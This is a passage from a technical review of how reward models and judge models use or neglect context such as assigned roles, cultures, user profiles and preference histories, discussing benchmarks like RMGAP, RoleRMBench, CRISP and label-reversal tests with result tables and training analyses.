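Another fair objection is that reward models learn from prompts addressed to an assistant, so instructions about how to assign ratings are unlike their training data, and no deployer would ask for bad answers. Still, some roles call for answers that are slightly worse by general standards. A tutor's hint is less complete than a worked answer, and an explanation for children leaves out facts that an expert would include. A reward model that rarely departs from those general standards will tend to fail on such items, and RPR will not reveal this because its responses are evenly matched.

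### A newer test with four requests for the same responses

No one seems to have published results from running RPR or Multifaceted Bench on reward models or judge models released in 2025 or 2026, although some could be buried in papers on other subjects. The same seems true of tests that swap a one-line job title in the system prompt. The closest recent evidence is RMGAP, from May 2026, in which Zhou and Li keep four responses fixed and swap the whole request. They also removed any source prompt with wording such as "you are" or "imagine", so the remaining prompts contain almost no assigned roles.

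They tested 24 configurations of reward models and judge models. The table gives some of their results as percentages, plus a calculated row for a scorer that ignores the request. Pairwise accuracy compares the right response with one rival at a time. Best of four requires the right response to beat all three rivals. Consistency is the share of cases in which three wordings of a request produce the same ranking.

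| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the request | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, trained reward model | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one at a time | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one at a time | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

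The best scorers picked the right response out of four about half the time, twice the chance rate. A developer who used one of them for best-of-N selection would still often keep a response written in the wrong style for the reader. The 8B Skywork model was right on 70% of pairwise comparisons and 49% of best-of-four choices. If its pairwise errors were independent, its best-of-four accuracy would be only about 34%, so its errors cluster on some requests while it gets every comparison right on others.

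Model size helped less than one might expect. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model matched a 235-billion-parameter judge model and gave far more stable rankings. Ties, which Zhou and Li count as errors, probably explain some of the low scores for judge models that rate one response at a time. One small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell to 43.8% pairwise accuracy under this scoring method, lower than a model would score by ignoring the request.

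The Skywork model's accuracy also varied by subject, from about 73% on both chat and safety questions to 65.9% on mathematics and code. Zhou and Li suggest that a derivation leaves less room for style, so differences between responses are harder to detect. A chemistry tutor's reply would be similarly hard to distinguish from the reference answer if it differed only in having a slightly warmer tone. The chemistry item avoids this problem because its hint withholds the result.

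The RMGAP figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 RPR figures. UltraRM's 77.3% on RPR scenarios is higher than any score on RMGAP, but RPR pairs differ mostly in content, while RMGAP responses differ mostly in style and length. Many reward models have strong general preferences about style and length.

### Accuracy within a role-play character

Ordinary role-play benchmarks use system prompts heavily but do not swap them. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark from four existing collections of role-play dialogue. Each item has a system prompt that assigns a character, such as Harry Potter, followed by a conversation and two candidates for the next message, both written for that same character and conversation. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language processing judged every comparison, and the researchers settled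 disagreements by majority vote. The items cover seven abilities, including storytelling, safety and keeping to the character.

The table shows the average accuracy over the seven abilities, and the accuracy on role consistency alone, for some of the models.

| Model | Average | Role consistency |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 70.6 | 67.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | 70.4 | 70.4 |
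| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o, as judge | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5, as judge | 67.6 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as judge | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2 | 60.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 47.2 | 39.4 |

The two weakest models in the table score at or slightly below chance, which is 50%. The researchers report that the best models score 10 to 15 points lower than they do on factual or safety benchmarks. Better training has helped. Two Skywork models based on Llama 3.1 are the same size, but the later one scores 12 points higher. The weaknesses Pitis and colleagues found in 2024 may therefore have changed, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, so newer general models have not necessarily fixed them.

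The individual columns are imprecise. Judging by its percentages, the role consistency column appears to be based on 71 items, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points at 67.6%, so the order of the top six models in that column means very little. The average is more precise but still uncertain by about 4 points.

An accuracy of 70% doesn't show how much the models used the character. Ding and colleagues kept a pair only if the chosen message was better on at least one of their criteria and no worse on any other, and the criteria include correctness, coherence and general helpfulness. A reward model could therefore pick the better-written message each time without using the information that the speaker is Harry Potter. A model may also use the character information correctly and still pick the rejected message because it rates engagement differently from the annotators.

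Two easy additions would improve this test. The first is to delete the character description and score the same pairs again. If accuracy stays at 70%, the description contributed nothing. The second is to swap in a new character for whom the losing message is the better one. For example, an anxious reply that is wrong for a boastful duellist may be right for a nervous apprentice. The swap would still test only fictional voices, and a model that handles them well might not do so in a job such as tutoring, where the role changes what the assistant should do as well as how it talks.

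### Accuracy within a culture

Cultural benchmarks have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues, who edited cultural labels as a control for wording, also tested scorers on 8,576 questions from ten cultures. Each question has one right answer and three wrong ones that language models wrote from mismatched cultural references, so chance is 25%. The best scorer was a judge model, Qwen3-235B, at 76.5%, and the best trained reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, reached 73.0%. The models did best on questions about safety and worst on questions about values.

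Each culture in this benchmark comes with its own language, so the results mix the effects of culture and language. INF-ORM, a trained reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 77.5% in English and 64.3% in Vietnamese, while Qwen3-235B scored 71.5% and 78.4%. INF-ORM may be less accurate about Vietnamese customs or may process Vietnamese text less well, and we can't determine which from the scores. A swap that changed only the country and kept the language the same would avoid this problem.

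*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios closer to ordinary social life. Each names a culture and describes a person deciding what to do in a situation where a local custom matters, but doesn't mention the custom. For NormCompass, a test set of 222 such scenarios, a language model wrote 8 or 16 answers to each, a reward model picked one, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was shown the custom, rated the pick from 1 to 5. The researchers ran the same best-of-N selection on CultureForest, an existing benchmark with its own scoring rules. Each selection is made within one culture, and neither test changes the context while keeping the answers fixed.

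| Method of selection | NormCompass, 8 answers | NormCompass, 16 answers | CultureForest, 8 answers | CultureForest, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 3.60 | 3.60 | 56.93 | 56.93 |
| Skywork Reward V2 Qwen3 (4B) | 3.70 | 3.71 | 56.01 | 55.37 |
| QRM Gemma-2 (27B) | 3.79 | 3.80 | 56.68 | 56.23 |
| INF-ORM Llama-3.1 (70B) | 3.82 | 3.83 | 55.95 | 55.44 |
| CRISP-RM (4B), trained on cultural scenarios | 3.89 | 3.92 | 59.54 | 60.23 |

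On NormCompass, the general reward models beat random choice by up to 0.23 points out of 5. On CultureForest, all seven tested did worse than random choice, and worse still when choosing from 16 answers than from 8. The differences are small, between 0.25 and 2.5 points. But a reward model whose preferences were unrelated to cultural fit would match random choice on average, however many answers it chose from. The widening gap therefore suggests that these models favour some quality associated with lower scores on CultureForest.

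A second experiment points to politeness as a possible explanation. For each scenario, Yuan and colleagues wrote three answers of similar fluency, style and length: one that follows the custom, one that is sensible but leaves out the decisive action, and one that does the opposite of what the custom requires. General reward models could often tell the answer that follows the custom from the one that leaves out the action, but were much less reliable at telling it from the opposite one. In a scenario about a farewell at a German workplace, where the custom is to open a present when you receive it, the general reward models preferred an answer that thanked everyone warmly and saved the present for later.

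CRISP-RM did better in this experiment and in both selection tests, but part of its lead on NormCompass may reflect agreement with one model's scoring, because GPT-5.6 Sol provided both the scores behind its training pairs and the ratings on the test. Two human annotators checked 100 responses and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as much as with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The lead on CultureForest is stronger evidence because CultureForest uses a different protocol.

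The published triplets vary the answer but keep the country fixed. A tester could easily turn the farewell scenario into a good swap item by keeping the two answers about the gift and moving the office to a country where people open gifts in private.

Relationships remain the least tested kind of role information. None of the tests described here changes a friend into a manager, or a brother into a client, and then has a reward model rank the same two messages again, and no well-known test elsewhere seems to either. The cultural scenarios include many relationships, such as supervisor and subordinate or host and guest, because Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 invent up to three settings for each custom and asked it to vary the people's relationships. But the same custom has to apply in all of its settings, and each setting has its own question and answers.

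## Results when the user is described by a profile or past choices

An assistant may know its user only through a stored profile or a record of earlier conversations. Such a context is harder for a reward model to use than a criterion or a situation, because the model has to pick out the relevant facts. Suppose a profile mentions that someone commutes by train, dislikes jargon and has a nut allergy, and this person asks how to thicken a soup. If one reply suggests ground almonds, that reply is worse because of the allergy, and the commute is irrelevant. If the context is a list of past choices, the model first has to infer what the person likes.

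The tests below change a description of someone's tastes or a record of their behaviour, not a social role.

### Five synthetic users

Pitis and colleagues extended their RPR dataset with five user profiles. They drew 20 sets of 20 response pairs, randomly marked one response in each pair as preferred, and had GPT-4 Turbo describe a user who would make those choices. GPT-4 Turbo then applied each description to 40 pairs, reading the responses in both orders. The researchers dropped four descriptions for which the model's choices agreed across the two orders less than 80% of the time. From the other 16, they picked five that led to clearly different choices, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the RPR test set as each of these users would. The requests and responses are the same for every user, so this is a context swap. However, the human check of RPR covered only the criteria and scenarios.

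The table gives agreement with the labels, in per cent. The fine-tuned model is the version of Mistral RM that the researchers trained on RPR.

| User's tastes | Fine-tuned, profile hidden | Fine-tuned, profile shown | UltraRM, profile shown | GPT-4 Turbo, profile shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ethical and cultural depth, technical rigour | 64.9 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 74.1 |
| 2. Precise, practical facts | 78.0 | 91.8 | 84.7 | 82.6 |
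| 3. Creative, story-like explanations | 31.3 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 76.9 |
| 4. Narrative, poetic language, cultural references | 37.0 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
| 5. Practicality, low cost, inclusivity, some humour | 53.0 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 64.8 |
| Average | 52.8 | 80.3 | 74.6 | 73.8 |

UltraRM averaged 74.6%, slightly below its 77.3% on scenarios, and GPT-4 Turbo scored one point lower than it did on scenarios. The largest Llama 3 Instruct model averaged 79.6%, close to the fine-tuned model.

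GPT-4 Turbo agreed with its own labels only 73.8% of the time, which may be partly because the labeling and the test used different procedures. When it wrote the labels, it read both responses together and reasoned about the profile before choosing. In the test, it rated each response separately from 1 to 10 without reasoning first, and the researchers broke ties at random. Some labels may also be unstable, since a profile could stay in the set even if changing the order of the responses altered up to 20% of the choices. If a fifth of a user's labels were effectively random, a perfect scorer would agree with only about 90% of that user's labels.

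The fine-tuned model did best on the second user, agreeing with 91.8% of that user's labels, but it already agreed with 78.0% of them when the profile was hidden. For the third user, the profile raised agreement from 31.3% to 81.5%. The third user's result is much better evidence that the model uses profiles, despite the lower accuracy.

The same column shows how much the users differ. With the profile hidden, the fine-tuned model makes the same choices for everyone, so the second and third users' labels must differ on at least 78.0 − 31.3 = 46.7% of the items. A scorer that ignores profiles is right for exactly one of these two users on each such item, so its average over the two can't exceed about 76.7%. UltraRM averaged 79.2%, so it must have changed some of its preferences between the two profiles. Mistral RM averaged about 75% before fine-tuning, which is just within the limit, but a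 scorer that ignored profiles could average that much only if its default preferences suited both users remarkably well.

Pitis and colleagues also tested whether past choices could replace the profile. GPT-4 Turbo read between 2 and 32 of a user's choices and wrote a profile, which the fine-tuned model then used. Average agreement was 63.7% with 2 choices, 69.6% with 8 and 76.2% with 32, compared with 80.3% for the original profile. So a few dozen choices contain most of the useful information, at least when a large model turns them into a profile first.

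### A benchmark that models can do well on without the profile

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested newer reward models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question came from a different user and was paired with a list of points that this user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered the points and one that avoided them. For the user's profile, a search program picked ten of their earlier questions as relevant to the new one, and the profile includes the explanations that accompanied those questions.

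In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues did not give the models the user's profile, because most reward models are trained only on requests and responses. Gemini-3-Flash, used as a judge model, scored highest and still chose the right response for 72% to 76% of questions, depending on the subject. The best trained reward model, InternLM2 with 7 billion parameters, reached 66% to 75%.

Ma and colleagues explain that a user's personal preferences partly overlap with what most people like. In one of their examples, a user with a problem at work wants advice on communicating with a supervisor. The chosen response encourages an open conversation, while the rejected one discusses technical matters. Most people would probably prefer the chosen response.

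The chosen and rejected responses also differ in ways that have little to do with the user. Human raters gave the chosen responses between 4.89 and 4.99 out of 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.72. The researchers regard the two groups as similarly good, and the gap is small compared with the gap in personal fit, where the averages were about 4.9 and 1.5. But a reward model could use even a small, consistent difference in quality to pick the right response.

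Style also partly predicts which response was chosen. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" picked the chosen response in up to 65% of cases. This is well above chance, but Ma and colleagues take it as evidence that style is not a reliable shortcut. In support of their view, the classifier had trained on examples from the benchmark, whereas the reward models had not, and paraphrasing every response changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

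When Gemini-3-Flash received the list of criteria as well as the profile, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This oracle result shows that the labels are consistent and that a model can apply the criteria once it has them, but not that the criteria can be worked out from the profile. Someone's ten earlier questions may give no hint of what they want this time, so part of the gap of more than 20 percentage points may be impossible to close.

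The reward models were less accurate with the raw profile in their input than with no profile. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to read the profile and predict the points the user would want. Replacing the profile with these predictions restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the no-profile level. This matches the RPR result, in which a large model also did the inference first.

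Training reward models with profiles improved accuracy inconsistently. The researchers trained five kinds of personalized reward model on two sizes of Llama 3. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter version, by up to 7.4 points, but in only 5 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter version. The highest accuracy in the experiment, 71.2%, came from a small Bradley-Terry model without the profile.

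These gains and losses are hard to interpret because each question has only one user. Suppose a profile raises a model's score from 75 to 77 correct answers out of 100. The model may have corrected two choices and changed nothing else, or corrected 14 and got 12 others wrong. A model that only got better at judging general quality could also gain two points. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a human-annotated benchmark that also covers reward models, includes a condition with no information about the user. This provides a baseline, but a net gain over it can still hide choices that the profile made worse.

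A context swap would limit a scorer that ignores profiles to 50% accuracy, but the existing responses can't be used for one. Gemini-3-Flash wrote each rejected response to fail to meet one user's wishes, not to satisfy another user's, so there may be no one who would prefer it. A tester would have to find two users with conflicting wishes about the same question and write a good response for each.

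### Replacing one person's history with another's

A simpler control is to replace the user's history with a stranger's. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, did this in 500 sessions, keeping the request and the candidate products unchanged. Three language models had to pick the product the user later bought. The user's own history improved the models' accuracy substantially, but a stranger's history of the same length left it close to what it was with no history, so the improvement did not come from the extra text alone.

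A stranger's history differs from the user's in subject as well as taste. If a user's past orders are all for running gear, a model may choose running shoes for them without any information about which shoes they like. Replacing those orders with a stranger's orders for kitchen equipment would lower accuracy even if the model had learned nothing about the user's taste.

In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) measured this problem by having a language model assign news articles to 15 categories with the help of six earlier articles from the user's profile. The model is not a reward model, but the same confusion could arise in a test of a reward model. The table shows the language model's accuracy with different histories.

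| History supplied | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4 |
| A random user's | 69.2 |
| A similar user's | 75.8 |
| Articles from other users, matched on category and similar in content | 78.4 |
| None, with a separate model trained to work without history | 77.1 |

Replacing the user's history with a random one lowered performance by 10.1 points, but using a history assembled from other people's articles on the same subjects lowered it by only 0.9. When Romanova and colleagues replaced the articles with category labels, the difference between the user's own labels and a random user's was 86% as large as the difference between the full histories. For users absent from the training data, the advantage of their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so there may be no advantage.

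The model depends on the history, since the wrong history makes it much less accurate. But it seems to use mostly the subject of the articles, not anything specific to the person. A reward model could likewise use a context without using the fact in it that should decide the preference. For example, it might favour technical answers because the history is full of medical questions, even though this user has rejected every technical answer.

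### Reversing the choices and keeping the text

To test for that fault, the tester can change which responses the user chose in the history and leave the text of the requests and responses unchanged. *Using Context Is Not Enough* applied this label-reversal test to small reward models based on Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). The researchers had trained the models to read a user's past comparisons before scoring a new response.

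The experiments used three datasets with simulated users. The simplest, UF-P-2, has two types of user. One always prefers the response rated higher for helpfulness, and the other prefers the one rated higher for honesty. UF-P-4 adds a type who cares about truthfulness and another who cares about following instructions. In PersonalLLM, each user's preferences come from a different weighted mixture of ten existing reward models.

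The test works as follows on UF-P-2:

1. The reward model receives four past comparisons, each with a request, a response marked as chosen and a response marked as rejected. The choices fit a user who values helpfulness.
2. The model scores two responses to a new request. Response A is more helpful and response B is more honest, so A should win. The researchers continue only if the model gets this right.
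3. They exchange the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of the past comparisons. All the requests and responses stay the same.
4. They check which simulated users could have made the altered choices. If only the user who values honesty fits, B should now win and the item is valid.
5. The model scores A and B again with the altered history. If B now scores higher, the prediction has flipped.

In the fourth step, the researchers discard cases where one past response was both more helpful and more honest than its rival. Both types of user would have chosen that response, so reversing the label would produce a history that fits neither of them.

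Swapping the user context flipped predictions in only 14.05% of cases on average, whereas a person who knew the two types of user would have changed their answer every time. For the Qwen model, the rate was 6.8% on UF-P-2 and 20.8% on UF-P-4.

A similar test could swap social roles. One context could state that Anna is the user's manager, and the other that the user is Anna's manager. Both contexts mention the same people and the same job, so a reward model whose scores depend only on the word "manager" would score a message to Anna about the same under both.

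### Why so few predictions flipped

The researchers use training figures to argue against the obvious explanation, that the models ignored the history. On UF-P-2, the Qwen model predicted 48.4% of the training preferences correctly without the history and 97.1% with it, while the Llama model predicted 49.6% without it and 99.8% with it. They conclude that the models use something in the history other than the preferences, perhaps the earlier questions.

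But these figures are for the pairs the models trained on. On new pairs from UF-P-2, the models that read the history were right only 53.3% (Qwen) and 51.9% (Llama) of the time, compared with 49.9% for both without the history. With 832 test items, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the models may have been guessing. The low flip rate on new pairs is therefore about what one would expect from a model that makes almost no use of the history.

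Memorization would explain both sets of figures. For each training item, the researchers drew four comparisons from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations. Almost every item therefore had its own combination of past questions, and the models could learn which answer went with each one. Training accuracy would then be nearly perfect, but almost none of it would carry over to new items. This is a version of the researchers' own explanation, that the models rely on the earlier questions, applied to the training data. To test it, they could randomly assign the labels in each history and retrain a model. If training accuracy still approached 97%, the models would not need the preferences to reach it.

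Guessing explains the results on UF-P-4 less well. The Qwen model was right in 60.5% of cases there with the history and 58.4% without it. Most of that accuracy comes from general preferences that suit several types of user, and these preferences could also keep a prediction from flipping. The researchers report flips but not changes in margin, so readers can't tell a small effect of the labels from no effect.

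Another possibility is that the models overlooked the labels. To test this, the researchers added an instruction to compare the chosen and rejected responses and reward similarity to the chosen ones. The Qwen model's flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on UF-P-2 and fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on UF-P-4. A model with half a billion parameters may not be good at following such an instruction, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation for larger models.

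Model size may also affect how well a model infers preferences. In the RPR experiment, GPT-4 Turbo extracted useful profiles from past choices, but it only had to describe the user, and another model did the scoring. Larger models do not always infer preferences well. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation*, a workshop paper on models that write responses, reports that off-the-shelf language models struggled to infer preferences from feedback in the prompt. Nobody seems to have run the label-reversal test on a large reward model.

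### Storing the choices in the model's weights

The researchers' remedy is a form of test-time training, which means adjusting some of a model's weights while it is in use. Their version reads the past comparisons one at a time and updates a weight matrix $W$ in some of the model's layers:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

Here $k^+$ and $k^-$ are lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected responses inside the model, $v$ is a direction that the model learns to associate with higher scores, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. When the model later scores a new response with representation $k$, the update changes the layer's output by

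$$\eta\, v\,\big[(k^+ - k^-)\cdot k\big]$$

If the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one, the bracket is positive and the output moves toward a higher score. Reversing the labels swaps $k^+$ and $k^-$, so the output moves the opposite way. Because the formula treats "chosen" and "rejected" as opposites, the model no longer has to learn from examples what they mean.

With this method, 77.81% of predictions flipped on average, compared with 14.05% when the same models read the history in the prompt. The table shows accuracy on new pairs, in per cent.

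| Model and use of the history | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Qwen, test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama, in the prompt | 51.9 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| Llama, test-time training | 74.5 | 64.6 | 62.5 |

The accuracy is the stronger evidence. The method reached about 75% on UF-P-2 with four comparisons, so neither model size nor the short history can fully explain why the other method did little better than guessing. The gains on UF-P-4 were much smaller, at 3.5 to 4.5 points.

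The high flip rate partly follows from the formula. *Using Context Is Not Enough* proves, for a simplified one-layer model, that reversing all the labels reverses the history's effect on the preference margin. An initially correct prediction therefore flips whenever that effect is larger than the model's general preference, whether or not the model has inferred what the user cares about.

The method could also change preferences that should stay the same. The researchers counted only reversals that should change the preference. They did not report how often predictions flipped when the altered history still favoured the same response, as when a user who values helpfulness and one who values honesty would both choose it. Without such invariance items, the 77.81% could partly reflect models following the labels too readily.

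## Why a reward model can ignore the role, and what training on swapped pairs changes

Test-time training changes how a finished reward model takes in a user's past choices, but the model probably starts to neglect context earlier, during ordinary Bradley-Terry training. That training reinforces any feature that separates the chosen response from the rejected one. If most chosen responses are more complete, more accurate and better organised than the rejected ones, a reward model can order most training pairs correctly without using the system prompt.

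### How a general rule crowds out the role

Suppose every training pair states a role. In a share $q$ of the pairs, the response most people would favour with no role stated is also preferred under the stated role. In the rest, the role reverses the preference. A reward model that scores only general quality scores the generally better response higher by a fixed margin, and its loss is lowest when that margin is $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$.

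Now suppose the model could also learn to score how well a response fits the role. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes each pair's margin upwards with a strength of $1-\sigma(\text{margin})$. That is $1-q$ on the pairs that the general rule already gets right and $q$ on the exceptions, so the average push towards using the role is

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

| Pairs in which the generally better response wins | Best fixed lead | Loss | Push towards using the role |
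|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

If the role rarely changes which response is preferred, a reward model can remove most of its training loss by learning to judge general quality, which leaves only a weak training signal for learning about roles. If the role reverses the preference in half the pairs, general quality no longer predicts which response is preferred, and the signal stays at full strength. The calculation assumes that the model learns general quality first, which seems likely because working out what a tutor should do takes an extra step.

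Mao and colleagues add that a training set contains only a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so two pairs seldom share responses. Each pair usually appears with only one prompt, so a reward model can lower its loss by learning about the responses alone. They tested this on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, with pairs from two of its training datasets. When they replaced each pair's prompt with others from the same dataset, the gap between the two responses' scores stayed centred on its original value.

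Mao and colleagues' result seems to contradict Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's experiment, where replacing the prompt with a fixed instruction removed most of the relation between scores and human ratings. But the models and datasets differ, and a reward model may well rely more on the responses for pairs it has already trained on. Mao and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence of how a model fits its training data than of how it scores new responses.

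### Removing or replacing part of the input

Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless of two replies. They then deleted more and more of the context (the earlier conversation and the current request), starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still picked the reply that people had chosen.

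| Share of the context removed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0 |
| 50% | 71.9 |
| 90% | 68.5 |
| 97% | 61.8 |

Removing the first 90% of the context lowered the score by only 3.5 points. Removing another 7% lowered it by 6.6 points, so this model uses the end of the context. In a 300-token context, the last 10% is 30 tokens, enough for a short question, but the last 3% is nine tokens, which may hold only part of the question.

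The data may also explain part of the small loss. When Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o mark which tenths of longer contexts mattered for judging the replies, the relevant parts were mostly near the end. A person shown only the last tenth might do almost as well as someone who had read everything, though the study didn't test this. This is a concern for deployers because a system prompt comes at the start, and training on such conversations does little to teach a reward model that the opening lines can decide which reply is better.

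In a real context swap from the same study, Dou and colleagues gave their HH-RLHF reward model the scenario pairs from RPR. It changed its preference correctly in only 19% of cases and kept the same preference under both scenarios in the other 81%. UltraRM's accuracy on these scenarios implies that it got both contexts right on at least about 55% of pairs. UltraRM is larger and was trained on several datasets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference, but it suggests that some reward models neglect context much more than others.

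Results differ in mathematics. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied reward models that score worked solutions and were trained on labels for correct and incorrect work, not on preference pairs. The researchers removed the question, replaced it with the question from another solution, or changed its numbers at random.

Each reward model then chose the best of several solutions, and the table shows the resulting average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, in per cent. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy, and the Llama models chose among 8 from a 1-billion-parameter policy.

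| Reward model | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scoring the final result | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scoring each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The reward models kept most of the benefit of selection when the question was removed, but three of the four lost nearly all of it or did worse than no selection when given the wrong question. Changing the numbers also moved the scores much more than deleting the question did, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

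Xu and colleagues conclude that these models check whether a text is consistent more than whether the reasoning answers the question. The models do not simply ignore the question, because replacing it made a difference. A likely explanation is that a worked solution repeats most of the question's numbers, so deleting the question removes little information, while a wrong question contradicts the solution in ways that are easy to detect.

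Checking whether a response is consistent with a role is harder. In the chemistry item, the hint and the worked answer both fit the question about 36 g of water, and neither contradicts the word "tutor". To recognize that the worked answer is unsuitable for a tutor to give, a reward model must have learned what tutors are for.

### Why attention weights do not prove neglect

Dou and colleagues also measured how much attention their reward model gives to the context. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier positions in a text when processing each position. Each earlier position gets a weight that sets how much it contributes, and the weights add up to 1. At the final position, where the model produces its score, the context received between 5% and 22% of the attention, depending on the layer. They take this as evidence that the model gives too little attention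 to the context.

The attention weights are weak evidence that the model neglects the context. The model has to use the response to tell two replies to the same prompt apart, yet the response received only 6% to 20% of the attention, and in most layers no more than the context did. Most of the attention went to two special markers, one at the start of the input and one between the context and the response.

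The marker between the context and the response received 27% to 40% of the attention from the final position. Because the marker comes after the context, earlier layers can have gathered information from the whole conversation there. The response's tokens can carry information about the context in the same way. Attention at the final position therefore misses indirect routes through which a role could affect the score. A large attention weight also proves little, since the model may use information from a position without that changing which response scores higher.

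Dou and colleagues report that the reward model attended more to the context on pairs it judged correctly than on pairs it judged wrongly. But in both groups, the weights they publish for this comparison add up to about 1 across the ten parts of the context, so they measure how attention was divided within the context, not how much the context received in total. Even a real difference might only mean that the correctly judged pairs were easier.

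Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that raises attention to the context. On an unfamiliar benchmark called RMB, the context's average share of attention more than doubled, from about 14% to 33%, but accuracy rose by less than two points, from 56.2% to 58.1% on helpfulness and from 66.7% to 68.3% on harmlessness. So to find out whether a reward model uses a role, a tester has to change the role and see how the margin changes.

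### A reward with and without the prompt

Mao and colleagues measure the influence of the prompt on the scores themselves. They write the reward as a sum,

$$r(x,y) = r_1(x,y) + r_2(y)$$

where $r_2$ is the prompt-free reward, which depends only on the response, and $r_1$ is the prompt-related reward, which needs both. Many splits would satisfy this equation, so they add a condition that picks one. For two responses, let $\Delta r(x)$ be the gap between their scores under prompt $x$, and $\Delta r_2$ the prompt-free part of that gap. They choose $\Delta r_2$ so that

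$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

After subtracting the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$, the model's preference between the two responses, averaged over prompts, should be neutral. This average gives more weight to prompts that were likely to produce these responses, so a question about soup counts for little when the responses are about leaves. The average falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so software can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval.

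The leaf item has two equally weighted contexts, with margins of −0.8 for the children and −2.1 for the biologists. The condition holds when the prompt-free gap $\Delta r_2$ is −1.45, because the remainders are then 0.65 and −0.65 and their probabilities average one half. The gap of −1.45 equals the general preference $g$ from the earlier measurements, and 0.65 equals the role effect $e$. With more contexts, the prompt-free gap can differ from the plain average. If three equally weighted prompts give gaps of 0, 0 and 6, the average is 2 but the prompt-free gap is only about 1.1, because one extreme prompt has limited influence on the average probability.

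To test whether $r_2$ picks up a known shortcut, Mao and colleagues used pairs from SHP, a public preference dataset, to build a training set in which the longer response won 80% of the time. They used a base model with 1 billion parameters. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly on pairs where the longer response won and fell on pairs where the shorter one did, which showed that the model was learning to prefer longer responses, as expected.

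They then used the split to decide which pairs to train on. In each batch, the software sorts the pairs into two groups by the prompt-free lead of the chosen response. It trains on the group with the smaller leads and returns the others to the pool for a limited number of later tries. When the lead is large, the model already favours the chosen response whatever the prompt, so more training on that pair would mostly strengthen the prejudice. Training on a pair with a negative lead helps to remove the prejudice, because there it favours the rejected response.

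On the length-biased data, this method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark without context swaps, from 50.6% to 55.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so neither model did much better than chance. The experiment is better evidence that the split detects a length preference than that the method produces a usable reward model.

### Training on pairs that reverse

A more direct remedy is to add training data in which general quality can't predict the preferred response. Pitis and colleagues did this with Mistral RM, the 7-billion-parameter reward model from their tests, and called the result a context-aware reward model. They trained it on about 34,000 samples, including roughly 10,000 from RPR criteria, 10,000 from RPR scenarios and 13,000 from UltraFeedback.

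The training data included one of the two criteria and one of the two scenarios from each RPR pair, each drawn at random, so the model did not always see both contexts for the same responses. It didn't need to, because choosing the context at random gives each response an equal chance of being preferred. Across thousands of pairs, a longer or more polished response wins no more often than its rival unless the context calls for it, which keeps $q$ near 50% in the calculation above.

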